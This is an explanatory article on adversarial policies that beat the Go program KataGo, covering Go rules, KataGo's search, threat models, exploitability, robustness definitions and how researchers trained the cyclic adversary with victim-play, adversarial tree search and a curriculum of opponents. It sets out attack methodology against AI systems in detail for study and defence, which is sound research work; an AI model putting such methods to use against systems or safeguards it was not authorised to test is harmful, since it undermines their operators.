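# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs: finding, explaining and repairing the circular-group weakness

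## Go, KataGo and the events in outline

Go is a board game in which two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. For a long time it was the classic board game at which computers lagged furthest behind people. That ended in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. David Wu released KataGo in 2019 and has kept improving it with the help of volunteers. It is the strongest Go program whose code and networks anyone can download.

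In 2022 researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, McGill University and FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well beyond the best human players, yet loses to amateurs. It wins mainly by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo then fails to defend.

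### The rules of the game

The full-size board has 19 horizontal and 19 vertical lines, and players place stones on the 361 points where the lines cross. Black plays first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them by occupying all their liberties. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a line, not diagonally, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, which is a little like check in chess, except that the player may ignore it.

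An eye is an empty point that a group completely encloses. If a group has only one eye, an opponent who has filled its outside liberties can capture it by playing into the eye, because that stone takes the group's last liberty and the player who has just moved makes captures first. Two separate eyes make a group safe, because a stone played in one while the other is open captures nothing and has no liberties itself. A group is alive if it has two eyes, or enough room to make two whenever the opponent attacks. It is dead if it has no way to make two eyes, reach a living group or capture the stones around it, even while its stones are still on the board.

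When two groups that each lack two eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first dies. Players count liberties to work out which group will win this race. A ring-shaped group with enemy stones inside and outside it can easily end up in such a race. The cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a ring like this, and it works because KataGo badly misjudges whether the ring is safe.

In a *seki*, two opposing groups both live without two eyes because neither side can attack without being captured. Wang and colleagues give an example with two empty points in a corner. A player who takes either point lets the opponent take the other and capture. Black wins by 8.5 points after passing, but playing on either point loses the corner, and Black then loses the game by 25.5 points.

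In some shapes, Black can capture a single stone, White can capture the capturing stone, and the two could repeat this forever. The *ko* rule prevents this by forbidding the immediate recapture. The player must first play elsewhere, usually a threat that the opponent has to answer, and may retake a turn later. *Superko* is a stronger rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Under "positional" superko, a position is defined by the stones alone, while under "situational" superko it also includes whose turn it is. One of the later exploits against KataGo depends on a recapture that superko forbids.

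Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. An early pass wastes a turn. Late in the game every remaining move may be worthless or harmful, as in the seki above, and then passing is right.

The studies of KataGo used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go* (2014), fit into ten short statements that a computer can apply without judgement. After the two passes, a player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points from which paths over empty points lead only to her colour. Every stone on the board counts, whether or not it is dead.

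Wang and colleagues explain that human players, by contrast, normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and if they can't agree, they play on or call a referee. On the online Go server KGS, players under Chinese rules who disagree resume the game and play the position out. Tromp and Taylor themselves allow removal by agreement as a practical shortcut.

Suppose White has walled off a connected area of 20 points with one hopeless black stone inside it. Two humans would remove the stone and give White 20 points. Under a literal Tromp-Taylor count, the other 19 points touch both colours and belong to nobody, while Black gets a point for the stone, so the margin shifts by 21 points in Black's favour. White can avoid this without losing points by capturing the stone before passing, since her own stones in her own area count the same as empty points. The pass attack,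 the first exploit that Wang and colleagues found, gets KataGo to pass before it has captured such stones.

In their games, the researchers adjusted the literal count slightly by removing enemy stones from inside any "pass-alive" group before scoring. KataGo's rules page defines such a group as one the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves. KataGo had trained on this combination of rules more than on any other, so these rules should have suited it.

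Two adjustments make games fairer. *Komi* is a fixed number of points that White receives for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent draws; Wang and colleagues used 6.5. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and gets *handicap stones*. Under the American Go Association's *AGA Concise Rules of Go* (1991), Black places these on the board before White makes the opening move. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine handicap stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

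### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, in which a neural network suggests and judges moves and a search uses the network to look ahead. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the network receives 22 yes-or-no facts about each point of the board, such as whether it holds a stone and of which colour, and 19 numbers about the whole game, such as which of the last five moves were passes and which rules apply. KataGo chooses its moves using two of the network's outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for every possible next move, including the pass, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network's other outputs, such as a forecast of who will own each point at the end, only speed up its learning.

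The search is called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It grows a tree of possible continuations, starting from the position on the board and adding one position at a time. Each step, or *visit*, walks down through the tree until it comes to a move that the tree does not yet contain. KataGo adds the resulting position, runs the network on it, and works the value head's estimate into the averages of all the positions along the path. At each fork where it is KataGo's turn, the walk takes the move *c* with the highest value of

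V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over everything explored below *c*, P(c) is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of positions in the tree from this fork down, N(c) is the number from *c* down, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy head but have been explored little. On the opponent's turn, the walk takes the move with the lowest value of V(c) minus the same bonus, since a low V(c) is good for the opponent.

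Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions below a fork with three possible moves. The policy head gave the moves probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the search has devoted 80, 19 and 1 positions to them, and their averages are 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50. Their totals are about 0.63, 0.67 and 0.60, so the next visit goes to the second move. The first move has a better average, but the search has visited the second less than its probability warrants. The third move gets very few visits because the policy head gave it such a low probability.

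After using all its visits, KataGo samples a move with probability proportional to N(c)^(1/τ). When τ is low, this is nearly always the move with the largest subtree. With only one visit, KataGo does no search and plays directly from the policy head.

More visits usually correct the network's mistakes, but every value the search averages comes from the same value head, except in lines that run to the end of the game. If the value head is wrong about a whole type of position, it will be wrong at most of the positions in the tree, and averaging more of them helps little until the search is deep enough to reach the capture.

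### Learning by self-play

KataGo learns from games it plays against itself and uses no human games. Each game provides two training targets, the search's move preferences in each position and the winner. Training pushes the policy head towards the search's preferences and the value head towards the actual result. Because the search plays better than the policy head alone, copying it improves the policy head. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

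KataGo became known for training with relatively little compute. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier program built on the AlphaZero method, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF's training had used thousands of them for two weeks. KataGo's run took 513 V100 GPU-days, the unit that studies of these attacks use (one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day). Its total training compute grew greatly as volunteers' computers took over generating games. Wang and colleagues first attacked a network from June 2022 with about 47 million parameters (the 2022 network, for short), and estimated that its training had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days and about 57 million games. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681 GPU-days for the same network. The choice of estimate affects comparisons with the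 compute used for attacks. For example, the original cyclic adversary, the first program to win with the ring, used 14% of KataGo's training compute by the lower estimate and 10% by the higher one.

A program trained only by self-play sees only the positions it tends to produce. Wu knew this well before anyone attacked KataGo, and has long started some self-play games (14%, according to Tseng and colleagues) from positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches, including a notoriously tricky opening sequence. But rings like those the adversary builds were not prominent enough in the training games for the 2022 network to learn how to handle them.

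### How strong it is

Go players measure strength in Elo points. A player 400 points above another should score about 91% against them. The usual source for professionals' ratings is goratings.org, where the top rating was 3,845 when Wang and colleagues made their estimates.

The researchers had no matches between the 2022 network and top professionals, so they estimated its strength through a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo, searching 80,000 positions (visits) a move, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They took this to mean a win rate of at least 90% against the best human, or a rating of 4,245 Elo points, though they concede that 20 wins out of 20 only guarantees about 83% at the usual confidence level. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was its equal, so they rated that network at 4,395 with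 80,000 visits. They extrapolated that it would be 834 points weaker at 1,600 visits. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points further down. Subtracting both gaps from 4,395 leaves 2,738 points, the level of a weak professional. As a check, they looked up search-free KataGo bots on the KGS server and found them ranked among some of Europe's top 100 players.

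From there, search makes a very large difference.

| Network | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network | 8 | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network | 512 | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | about 5,120 | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 network | 64 | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
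| May 2024 network | 64 | 3,967 | Tseng and colleagues |

At 8 visits the 2022 network would be among the top 500 players in the world, and Wang and colleagues call it superhuman beyond 128 visits. Tseng and colleagues set a lower threshold of 64 visits for the later and stronger networks of December 2023 and May 2024. The rating at that threshold, 3,951, is only 74 points above the highest human rating they found, 3,877, which implies winning about 60% of games against that player at his peak. At 4,096 visits, the setting used in the best-known results against KataGo, even the best human would have almost no chance of winning.

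All these estimates assume that rating differences add up, so that A's margin over C follows from A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails for their own adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats strong humans. The estimates are reasonable for KataGo against opponents who try to play good Go, but they do not apply to opponents who do something else.

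### The match of July 2026

In July 2026 KataGo lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the 26-year-old world number one, who had a two-stone handicap, a head start of roughly 18 points. Shin chose two stones himself, according to Son Min-ho, a reporter for the *Korea JoongAng Daily*, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and three would have favoured him. In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move upset his preparation, and he resigned after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points after playing a long memorised opening and cutting through a large white group in the centre. The paper reported that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. Shin won the third game, on 21 July, more comfortably, by 11.5 points according to *The Korea Times*.

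If a "variation" there is a visit, KataGo was playing far above any of the superhuman thresholds. It also started each game in a position it would normally lose. Judging by Shin's margins, KataGo won back about 13 points in the second game and about 7 in the third, which would probably have been enough to beat him both times on level terms. The result suggests that the gap between the best human and KataGo is nearer two stones than the six some analysts had suggested, at least for a player who has spent months preparing. But the match was only three games, and Shin said afterwards that he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently even with two stones. The match has little bearing on the ring trick, because Shin won by playing Go very well with a head start, whereas the 2022 adversary started level and played badly.

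### The order of events

The 2022 network dates from June of that year, and the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2022. In mid-December 2022 Wu began repairing KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By the time the International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in July 2023, the researchers had retrained their adversary, and it was winning nearly half of its games against a repaired network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two newer attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues released their study of three ways to defend a Go program in June 2024, and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in 2025.

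## Deciding what counts as an exploit and what counts as a defence

Every Go program loses to a strong enough opponent, so a loss alone does not reveal a flaw. A repaired program that beats its old attacker may still lose to a new one. To claim an exploit or a repair, researchers have to decide in advance what the attacker may do and what result would count.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and control. Wang and colleagues treat the attack as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker controls one player, the adversary, which can only place stones or pass. The other is the victim, a program whose network does not change.

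The attacker has *gray-box access* to the victim. It can run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it cannot see the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Tseng and colleagues add that it cannot compute gradients through the network, which would show how small changes to the input change the output. This is stricter than the real situation, since anyone can download KataGo's weights, but full access would make the contest trivial because the attacker could copy the victim and win half the games without any training.

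The assumption of a fixed victim comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), who studied simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. They point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the victim also turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Because the victim's replies follow fixed probabilities, the adversary can treat them as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to look for a way to win. A victim that kept learning during the attack would change as the adversary trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, but it falls outside the threat model.

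### Exploitability

The standard measure of how badly a player can lose is its *exploitability*:

exploitability(v) = max over all policies π of u(π, v) − u*

Here v is the victim, a policy π is a complete way of playing, and u(π, v) is the average result of π against v, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The average result when both sides play perfectly is u*, which is zero by symmetry if the players take Black and White equally often. An adversary that wins 97% of such games against v averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a possible 1.

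That figure is only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The formula uses the *best response*, the best of all possible policies against the victim, and training may have left the adversary well short of it. A failed adversary therefore doesn't show that the victim is hard to exploit. Researchers can compute exact exploitability for some small games, but Go, with around 10^172 possible positions, is far too large.

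Nobody doubted that KataGo's exploitability was above zero, meaning that some strategy could beat it, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. The open question was whether anyone could find such a strategy with little compute, since self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train them away.

### Telling a trick from better play

One way to beat KataGo is to train a copy of it for longer or let it search more deeply. Wang and colleagues rule this out by tracking how much compute the adversary uses for training and search, alongside its win rate. Low compute is not enough by itself, though, because a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player than KataGo in a fraction of the time, and they say they would hesitate to call that an attack.

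They therefore also look for *non-transitivity*, a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Their baseline is a human amateur. If the adversary had won by playing better Go, the amateur should have lost to it too. The loop shows that the adversary's success depends on something peculiar to the victim, and the small amount of compute used to train the adversary shows that an attacker could find the weakness in practice.

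### Why a cheap exploit seemed unlikely

In theory, self-play should produce players with no such weakness. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by switching strategy, and in a two-player zero-sum game a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Wang and colleagues cite proofs, going back to George Brown in 1951, that idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium.

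In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest self cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. In Brown's method, each player replies to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, and the averages settle at one third for each move, a strategy nobody can exploit. KataGo's training is closer to the first program. It learns from a moving window of recent games, its updates only approximate a best reply, and its games cover a tiny share of the possible positions. David Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play can fail to converge in games with cycles like this one.

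Go might still escape the problem if loops are rare among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that they are. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in loops. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest play, where the outcome depends mostly on skill.

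"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In the proof, each player first fills its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Ordering 180 points can encode about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up in the same table who is supposed to win, and the loser resigns. No sensible player would do this, so the paper places such strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top, well below the strongest play at its tip.

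The evidence for the narrow tip is weaker. For each game they sampled about 1,000 programs, built from two standard search methods at different strengths, including some that aimed to lose. They then sorted the programs into groups by repeatedly taking out those that an equilibrium would mix together. The groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top, but the Go programs played on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), found the same shape in real-world data, with loops fading at high and low ratings. Neither result covers programs trained to beat one particular opponent, because samples of ordinary players contain few or none.

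In the simplest version of the theory, strategies fall into layers, and everything in one layer beats everything in the layers below. No loop can cross layers, so the loop of adversary, KataGo and amateur would put all three in the same layer, with KataGo far from the top. Czarnecki and colleagues consider this version too simple for real games. In their looser version, a group as a whole does at least as well as a weaker group, but an individual strategy can still lose to one in the weaker group. That version can be true of Go even if KataGo has a serious weakness. They had also warned that training could settle on highly exploitable strategies, citing the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

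### Earlier attacks

Others had attacked game-playing programs before Wang and colleagues, but with different powers. The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' work could do the least. They controlled the opponent's body in a physics simulator and saw the victim's actions, but could not query its network on positions they chose. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, after training for under 3% as many time steps as the victim.

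A runner blinded to the blocker's position beat the same adversary 99% of the time, though it did worse against normal blockers. So the adversary was winning by affecting what the runner saw, and the results formed a loop where one would expect a ranking of players. Odd behaviour alone didn't explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses. Adversaries in that game won 88%, 62% and 45% of bouts against three victims, and the last two rates were below what normal opponents achieved. The victims also played worse than humans would, which left open whether more capable programs would have the same weakness.

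Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering that in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their attacker played ordinary games of Go against a private replica of AlphaZero and could consult the replica's policy while looking ahead, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary does. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the replica did no search and 65% when it searched 800 visits a move. They estimate that the replica at 800 visits was at least as good as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. This attack is the nearest forerunner of the one on KataGo, but it doesn't settle whether a clearly superhuman program would also lose.

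Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, studied an attacker that alters positions instead of playing games. It takes a position from a recorded game, adds one or two "meaningless" stones and checks whether the program now blunders. A stone counts as meaningless if a strong version of KataGo, searching 800 positions, changes its estimated chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points. An attack succeeds only if the added stones lead the program to a move that loses at least 50 points, while the move it originally chose remains good.

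They tried this on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. With two added stones, they found at least one position in every game where KataGo blundered when it searched up to 25 positions. When it searched 50, they found one in 68% of games, or 21% with only one added stone. In one example, KataGo rushed to save four stones when it could have captured a much larger group. Amateurs agreed after a short look that 90% of a sample of the added stones were pointless. When the program had used search, they could confirm only 70% of the blunders, because search made the errors subtler.

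This is a weaker result than a won game, for two reasons that Wang and colleagues give. First, KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board. The attacker always adds a turn for each side, so the history shows KataGo having just passed or played a pointless stone, which it had no reason to do. Second, an attacker who can dictate the victim's moves could also make it resign. Experiments by Lan and colleagues support the point about history. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate against the search-free network fell from 84% to 58% for the one-stone attack and from 100% to 89% for the two-stone attack. The false history therefore caused part of the effect, but much of it remained, so the network's judgement in those positions was fragile. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a game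 into such positions.

Critics objected to the pass attack because it wins only if nobody removes dead stones before counting. Under realistic scoring, they wrote, KataGo would still win. The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which captures the victim's stones.

### Three tests for a defence

Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary that had been beating it, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the repair. A defence therefore needs more than one test, because it may stop a fixed attack but do nothing against an adaptive one, which is trained afresh against the repaired program.

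Tseng and colleagues therefore give three definitions of robustness, each based on what any attacker could achieve. The first is *human robustness*. A program is not human-robust if an all-knowing observer, able to pause it at any point, could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would consistently and intentionally do substantially better without hindsight. In Go, "substantially better" means turning a loss into a win.

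The definition includes an observer because otherwise the person would have to guess when the program was about to fail, or else play better than it throughout. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but happens to block some attacks, and they would lose that protection as they improved. The definition also covers only a specified set of opponents, here those that an attacker could train with reasonable compute and gray-box access. Without that limit, no program would pass, because one can imagine an opponent that beats every program but resigns as soon as a person steps in. Against the cyclic attack, an amateur would only need to capture the stones inside the ring in time.

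*Training-compute robustness* at level p is the least training compute needed to produce an adversary that beats the victim in at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. The minimum is over all possible training methods, so any successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so that network's robustness at p = 0.03 is at most 2,223 GPU-days, about 10% of the compute used to train the network. When a new adversary starts from an earlier one, Tseng and colleagues also count the compute used to train the earlier one, which avoids understating the total.

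The ratio of the adversary's training compute to the victim's can mislead when the victim was trained with little compute. One program trained for only 563 GPU-days lost to an adversary that had used 467% as much compute, a ratio that reflects the victim's small compute budget more than its defences.

*Inference-compute robustness*, which they call more speculative, is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as it gets more search per move. They compare this with the rise against a copy of the program whose search is fixed. By the ratings given earlier, the 2022 network would win half its games against a search-free copy when it doesn't search either, and practically all of them at 4,096 visits. Against Wang and colleagues' adversaries, the same increase in search raised its win rate only from less than 1% to less than 3%. A program can do well on this test and still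 fail the other two. Some of the later attacks weakened as the victim searched more, but they took little compute to train and led the victim into blunders that an amateur would have avoided.

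## Training an attacker against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with KataGo's existing learning method. They used its training code but changed the opponent and the search. The first run, against KataGo as released, produced the *pass adversary*, which wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. For the second run, they started again with a fresh network and barred the victim from passing as long as it had a legal move outside its own safe territory. This run produced the original cyclic adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers added the restriction to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack".

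### Victim-play

In self-play, one network plays both colours and learns from every move. In *victim-play*, the adversary plays all its games against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn. Training on the victim's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate the victim instead of beating it. Without them, each game supplies about half as much training data for the policy head as a self-play game does.

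The adversary's main training targets are the same as KataGo's, but its opponent is always the victim. Its value head therefore estimates the chance of beating that particular victim, blunders included, rather than the chance of beating a player as good as KataGo. If a strong player could easily defend a group but the victim nearly always fails to, the adversary's value head should rate the position as almost won, even though an amateur would call it lost.

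### A small network that starts from random numbers

The adversary's network has 6 blocks (groups of layers) and 96 channels (grids that hold one number for each point of the board), while the 2022 network has 40 blocks and 256 channels. The adversary's network has one million parameters, about 1/47 as many as the 2022 network, and needs about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position. It is no bigger than the networks KataGo used at the start of its own training.

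The researchers gave this network random weights because gray-box access didn't allow them to copy the victim's weights, and because they wanted the adversary to explore. Starting from random weights, it may reach positions that good players never do, while a network that starts as a strong Go player may only become slightly stronger.

The drawback is that a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent. If every game is a loss, the value head may end up learning only to predict a loss in every position. KataGo's extra outputs help. One predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so even a lost game on the full board provides 361 training targets that show which stones survive.

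Most of KataGo's other settings stayed as they were. The researchers switched off the features that make KataGo useful as a teacher under many conditions, such as handicap games and varying komi, because the adversary only had to win under one set of rules. They kept KataGo's mixture of board sizes, so only 35% of the training games took place on the full 19×19 board and the rest on boards from 7×7 upwards. (A typing error in the configuration swapped the komi for 8×8 and 9×9 boards, which can hardly have mattered for the full-size results.)

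### Searching with the victim's replies built in

KataGo's search uses KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's moves. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is KataGo, but it would be a mistake in victim-play, because the adversary's network plays nothing like the victim's. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search and called the new version *adversarial MCTS* (A-MCTS).

On the opponent's turn, ordinary search favours the moves that look worst for the searching player, so it models an opponent who looks for the strongest reply.

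A-MCTS drops that assumption. On the victim's turn, the walk draws a move at random, using the probabilities from the victim's own policy head. On the adversary's turn, it takes the move *c* with the highest value of

V*(c) + α · P(c) · √(W − 1) / (1 + W(c))

This is KataGo's own formula with a few changes. The probability P(c) now comes from the adversary's policy head. W and W(c) are sums of weights, which replace N and N(c), the numbers of positions below the fork and below *c*. V*(c) is the average value below *c* under the same weights. A position's weight depends on whose turn it is:

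- 1 if it is the adversary's turn, or if the game has ended there
- 0 if it is the victim's turn and the game is still going on

Those positions probably get zero weight because the search evaluates them with the victim's network, whose value head the attack is meant to fool. If its estimates entered the averages, the search would undervalue the positions the adversary should aim for. After the last visit, the adversary samples its move with probability proportional to W(c)^(1/τ), as KataGo does with N(c).

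A move not yet in the tree has no average, so both searches give it the average of the position before it, minus a penalty that grows with the total probability of the moves already explored there. This makes the searches slower to try unlikely moves once they have explored the likely ones.

As an illustration, take invented numbers for one selection step with α set to 1. The position at the fork has a total weight of 17: 13 below move A, 3 below move B, and 1 for the position itself. Move A has an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.6. Move B has an average of −0.05 and a probability of 0.4. The square root of 16 is 4, so the scores are

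A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 4 / 14 = 0.27

B: −0.05 + 0.4 × 4 / 4 = 0.35

A has looked better so far, but the walk goes to B because the search has explored B little relative to its probability. If B's weight rose to 5 and its average stayed at −0.05, the total would be 19 and the scores would be 0.28 for A and 0.23 for B, so the search would go back to A.

This part of the formula works much as it does in ordinary search. The larger difference comes from the victim's turns, as another invented case illustrates. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins the game unless the victim finds the single correct reply, in which case the adversary loses. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Ordinary search, once it has found the correct reply, keeps returning to it, and the value of the trap sinks towards −1. But if the victim's policy head gives the correct reply a probability of only 10%, A-MCTS values the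 trap at

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If the victim finds the correct reply with probability *p*, the trap is worth 1 − 2*p*, so the adversary should prefer it to a solid move worth 0.3 whenever *p* is below 0.35. A good player would reject the trap because a good opponent would refute it. A search that chooses well against one victim can therefore produce moves that lose to an amateur.

The adversary uses 600 visits a move, close to the number KataGo used in its own early training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that roughly half of these visits fall on the victim's turns and so run the victim's network. The 2022 victim network needs 48 times as much arithmetic as the adversary's, so simulating the victim takes up nearly all the computation in the adversary's search. A somewhat bigger adversary network would have added little to the total.

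Against the 2022 network playing with 4,096 visits, the original cyclic adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits. Going above 600 did not help and may have hurt it. Some later attackers used no search and still won between 13% and 29% of their games against victims searching 512 positions. Training had evidently put much of the attack into the policy head, so the adversary could use it without search.

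### How closely to imitate the victim

The adversary's estimate of 0.8 for the trap is right only if the victim plays directly from its policy head, without searching. A victim that searches may find the correct reply every time, making the trap worth −1. Wang and colleagues describe four versions of A-MCTS, which differ in how they predict the victim's moves.

| Version | Where the victim's replies come from | Accuracy | Cost |
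|---|---|---|---|
| S (sample) | The victim's policy head | Nearly exact if the victim doesn't search; underestimates a victim that does | Lowest |
| S++ | The victim's policy head, averaged over rotated and reflected boards | Closer for a victim without search; same weakness against search | Up to 8 times as much for simulating the victim |
| R (recursive) | A separate search by the victim at each of its turns | Exact if the settings match, apart from chance in the choice of move | Multiplied by the victim's number of visits |
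| VM (victim model) | A copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the moves it plays against the adversary | Possibly better than S; untested | Same as S during play, plus training a second network |

A Go board looks the same under eight rotations and reflections. When KataGo plays without search, or evaluates the position at the top of its search tree, it averages the network's output over a random selection of these views. Unlike S, S++ models this averaging, but the original cyclic adversary did just as well with S.

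VM should offer the best trade-off, but its predictor starts from the victim's weights, which an attacker with gray-box access doesn't have. The attacker could train the predictor from random weights instead, but imitators in a 2022 study of simulated control tasks needed tens of millions of time steps to learn their victims' behaviour, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to require more.

R is the natural choice against a victim that searches, but it takes a lot of computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits per move, fully simulating a victim that uses 4,096 visits adds about 2.5 million visits to each of the adversary's moves. A compromise is to simulate a victim that searches much less than the real one. With 100 simulated victim visits, the adversary needs 600 × 100 = 60,000 extra visits per move, or about 30,000 if only half of its own visits fall on the victim's turns. Both figures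 are small compared with the search of a real victim that uses a million visits per move.

The researchers tested this compromise in 50 games against a victim with a million visits. The adversary, using S++, lost nine. In five of those, a Go expert on the team found a position where the adversary had a guaranteed win but then made a mistake that lost it. Rerunning the adversary's search with R corrected the mistake in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000. These five positions were chosen because S++ had failed in them, so the results can't give a win rate, but they show that even a crude simulation of the victim's search can stop the adversary from losing a won game.

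Full games showed the same pattern. An older and weaker cyclic adversary, trained for 498 million steps, won all its test games with R but lost some with S++ as the victim's search grew. (KataGo trains on each recorded position about four times, and each use counts as one step.) The pass adversary beat a victim with 8 visits in 88% of games with R and 15% with S, but at 16 visits it won only 8% with R. The final cyclic adversary did so well with S that R gave no improvement, at least up to 128 victim visits, the most the researchers had the resources to test. They used S for both training runs.

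The choice of S explains some defeats. In four of ten games that the cyclic adversary lost, the expert found that it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let the victim save the ring. In some of these games, S delayed the capture because it assumed that the victim would not look ahead, whereas R chose to capture.

### A ladder of opponents

Even with the extra outputs, a randomly initialized network would learn very slowly against the 2022 network. The researchers therefore used a *curriculum*, a series of opponents from easy to hard, and moved the adversary to the next opponent whenever its win rate passed a threshold. KataGo's developers publish its networks from every stage of training, known as *checkpoints*, and these supplied the opponents. The 2022 network is number 505 in the researchers' list. Larger networks were already available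 and were perhaps 150 Elo points stronger, but they had played too few rated games to be sure.

The pass adversary trained first against checkpoint 127, about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, then against checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469, and finally against the 2022 network. None of these opponents used search, and the adversary moved to the next one once it won more than 50% of its games. Wang and colleagues started with checkpoint 127 to save compute, since it was the strongest of the 20-block networks. It also happened to be an easy first opponent, as without search it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

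Once early passing was barred, checkpoint 127 no longer lost to random moves, which is probably why the second run had to start from an earlier checkpoint. It began with checkpoint 39, a 6-block network the same size as the adversary's, and passed through checkpoints 49, 63, 79 and 99 before reaching checkpoint 127 and following the first run's route to the 2022 network.

From there the opponent's network stayed the same and its search grew. The number of visits doubled repeatedly from 1 to 1,024, went to 1,600 and 4,096, and then doubled repeatedly again until it reached 131,072 in the 28th and last stage. The threshold rose from 50% to 75% once the opponent used two visits.

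A higher threshold makes sense when each stage takes about twice as much compute as the one before. The adversary learns less per game by staying longer against an opponent it already beats, but those games take less compute than games in the next stage. In their later runs, Tseng and colleagues usually kept the threshold at 75% and, for this reason, raised it to 90% at around 512 victim visits.

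Some steps in their runs were too large. One adversary made almost no progress when the victim went straight from four visits to eight, so they added stages at five, six and seven. The same run moved from 128 to 256 visits too early, and the win rate collapsed, recovering only after they moved the victim back to 128. In another run, they used 420 GPU-days on games against a weaker, intermediate version of the victim, and later concluded that they could probably have skipped this stage and started against the final version at four visits.

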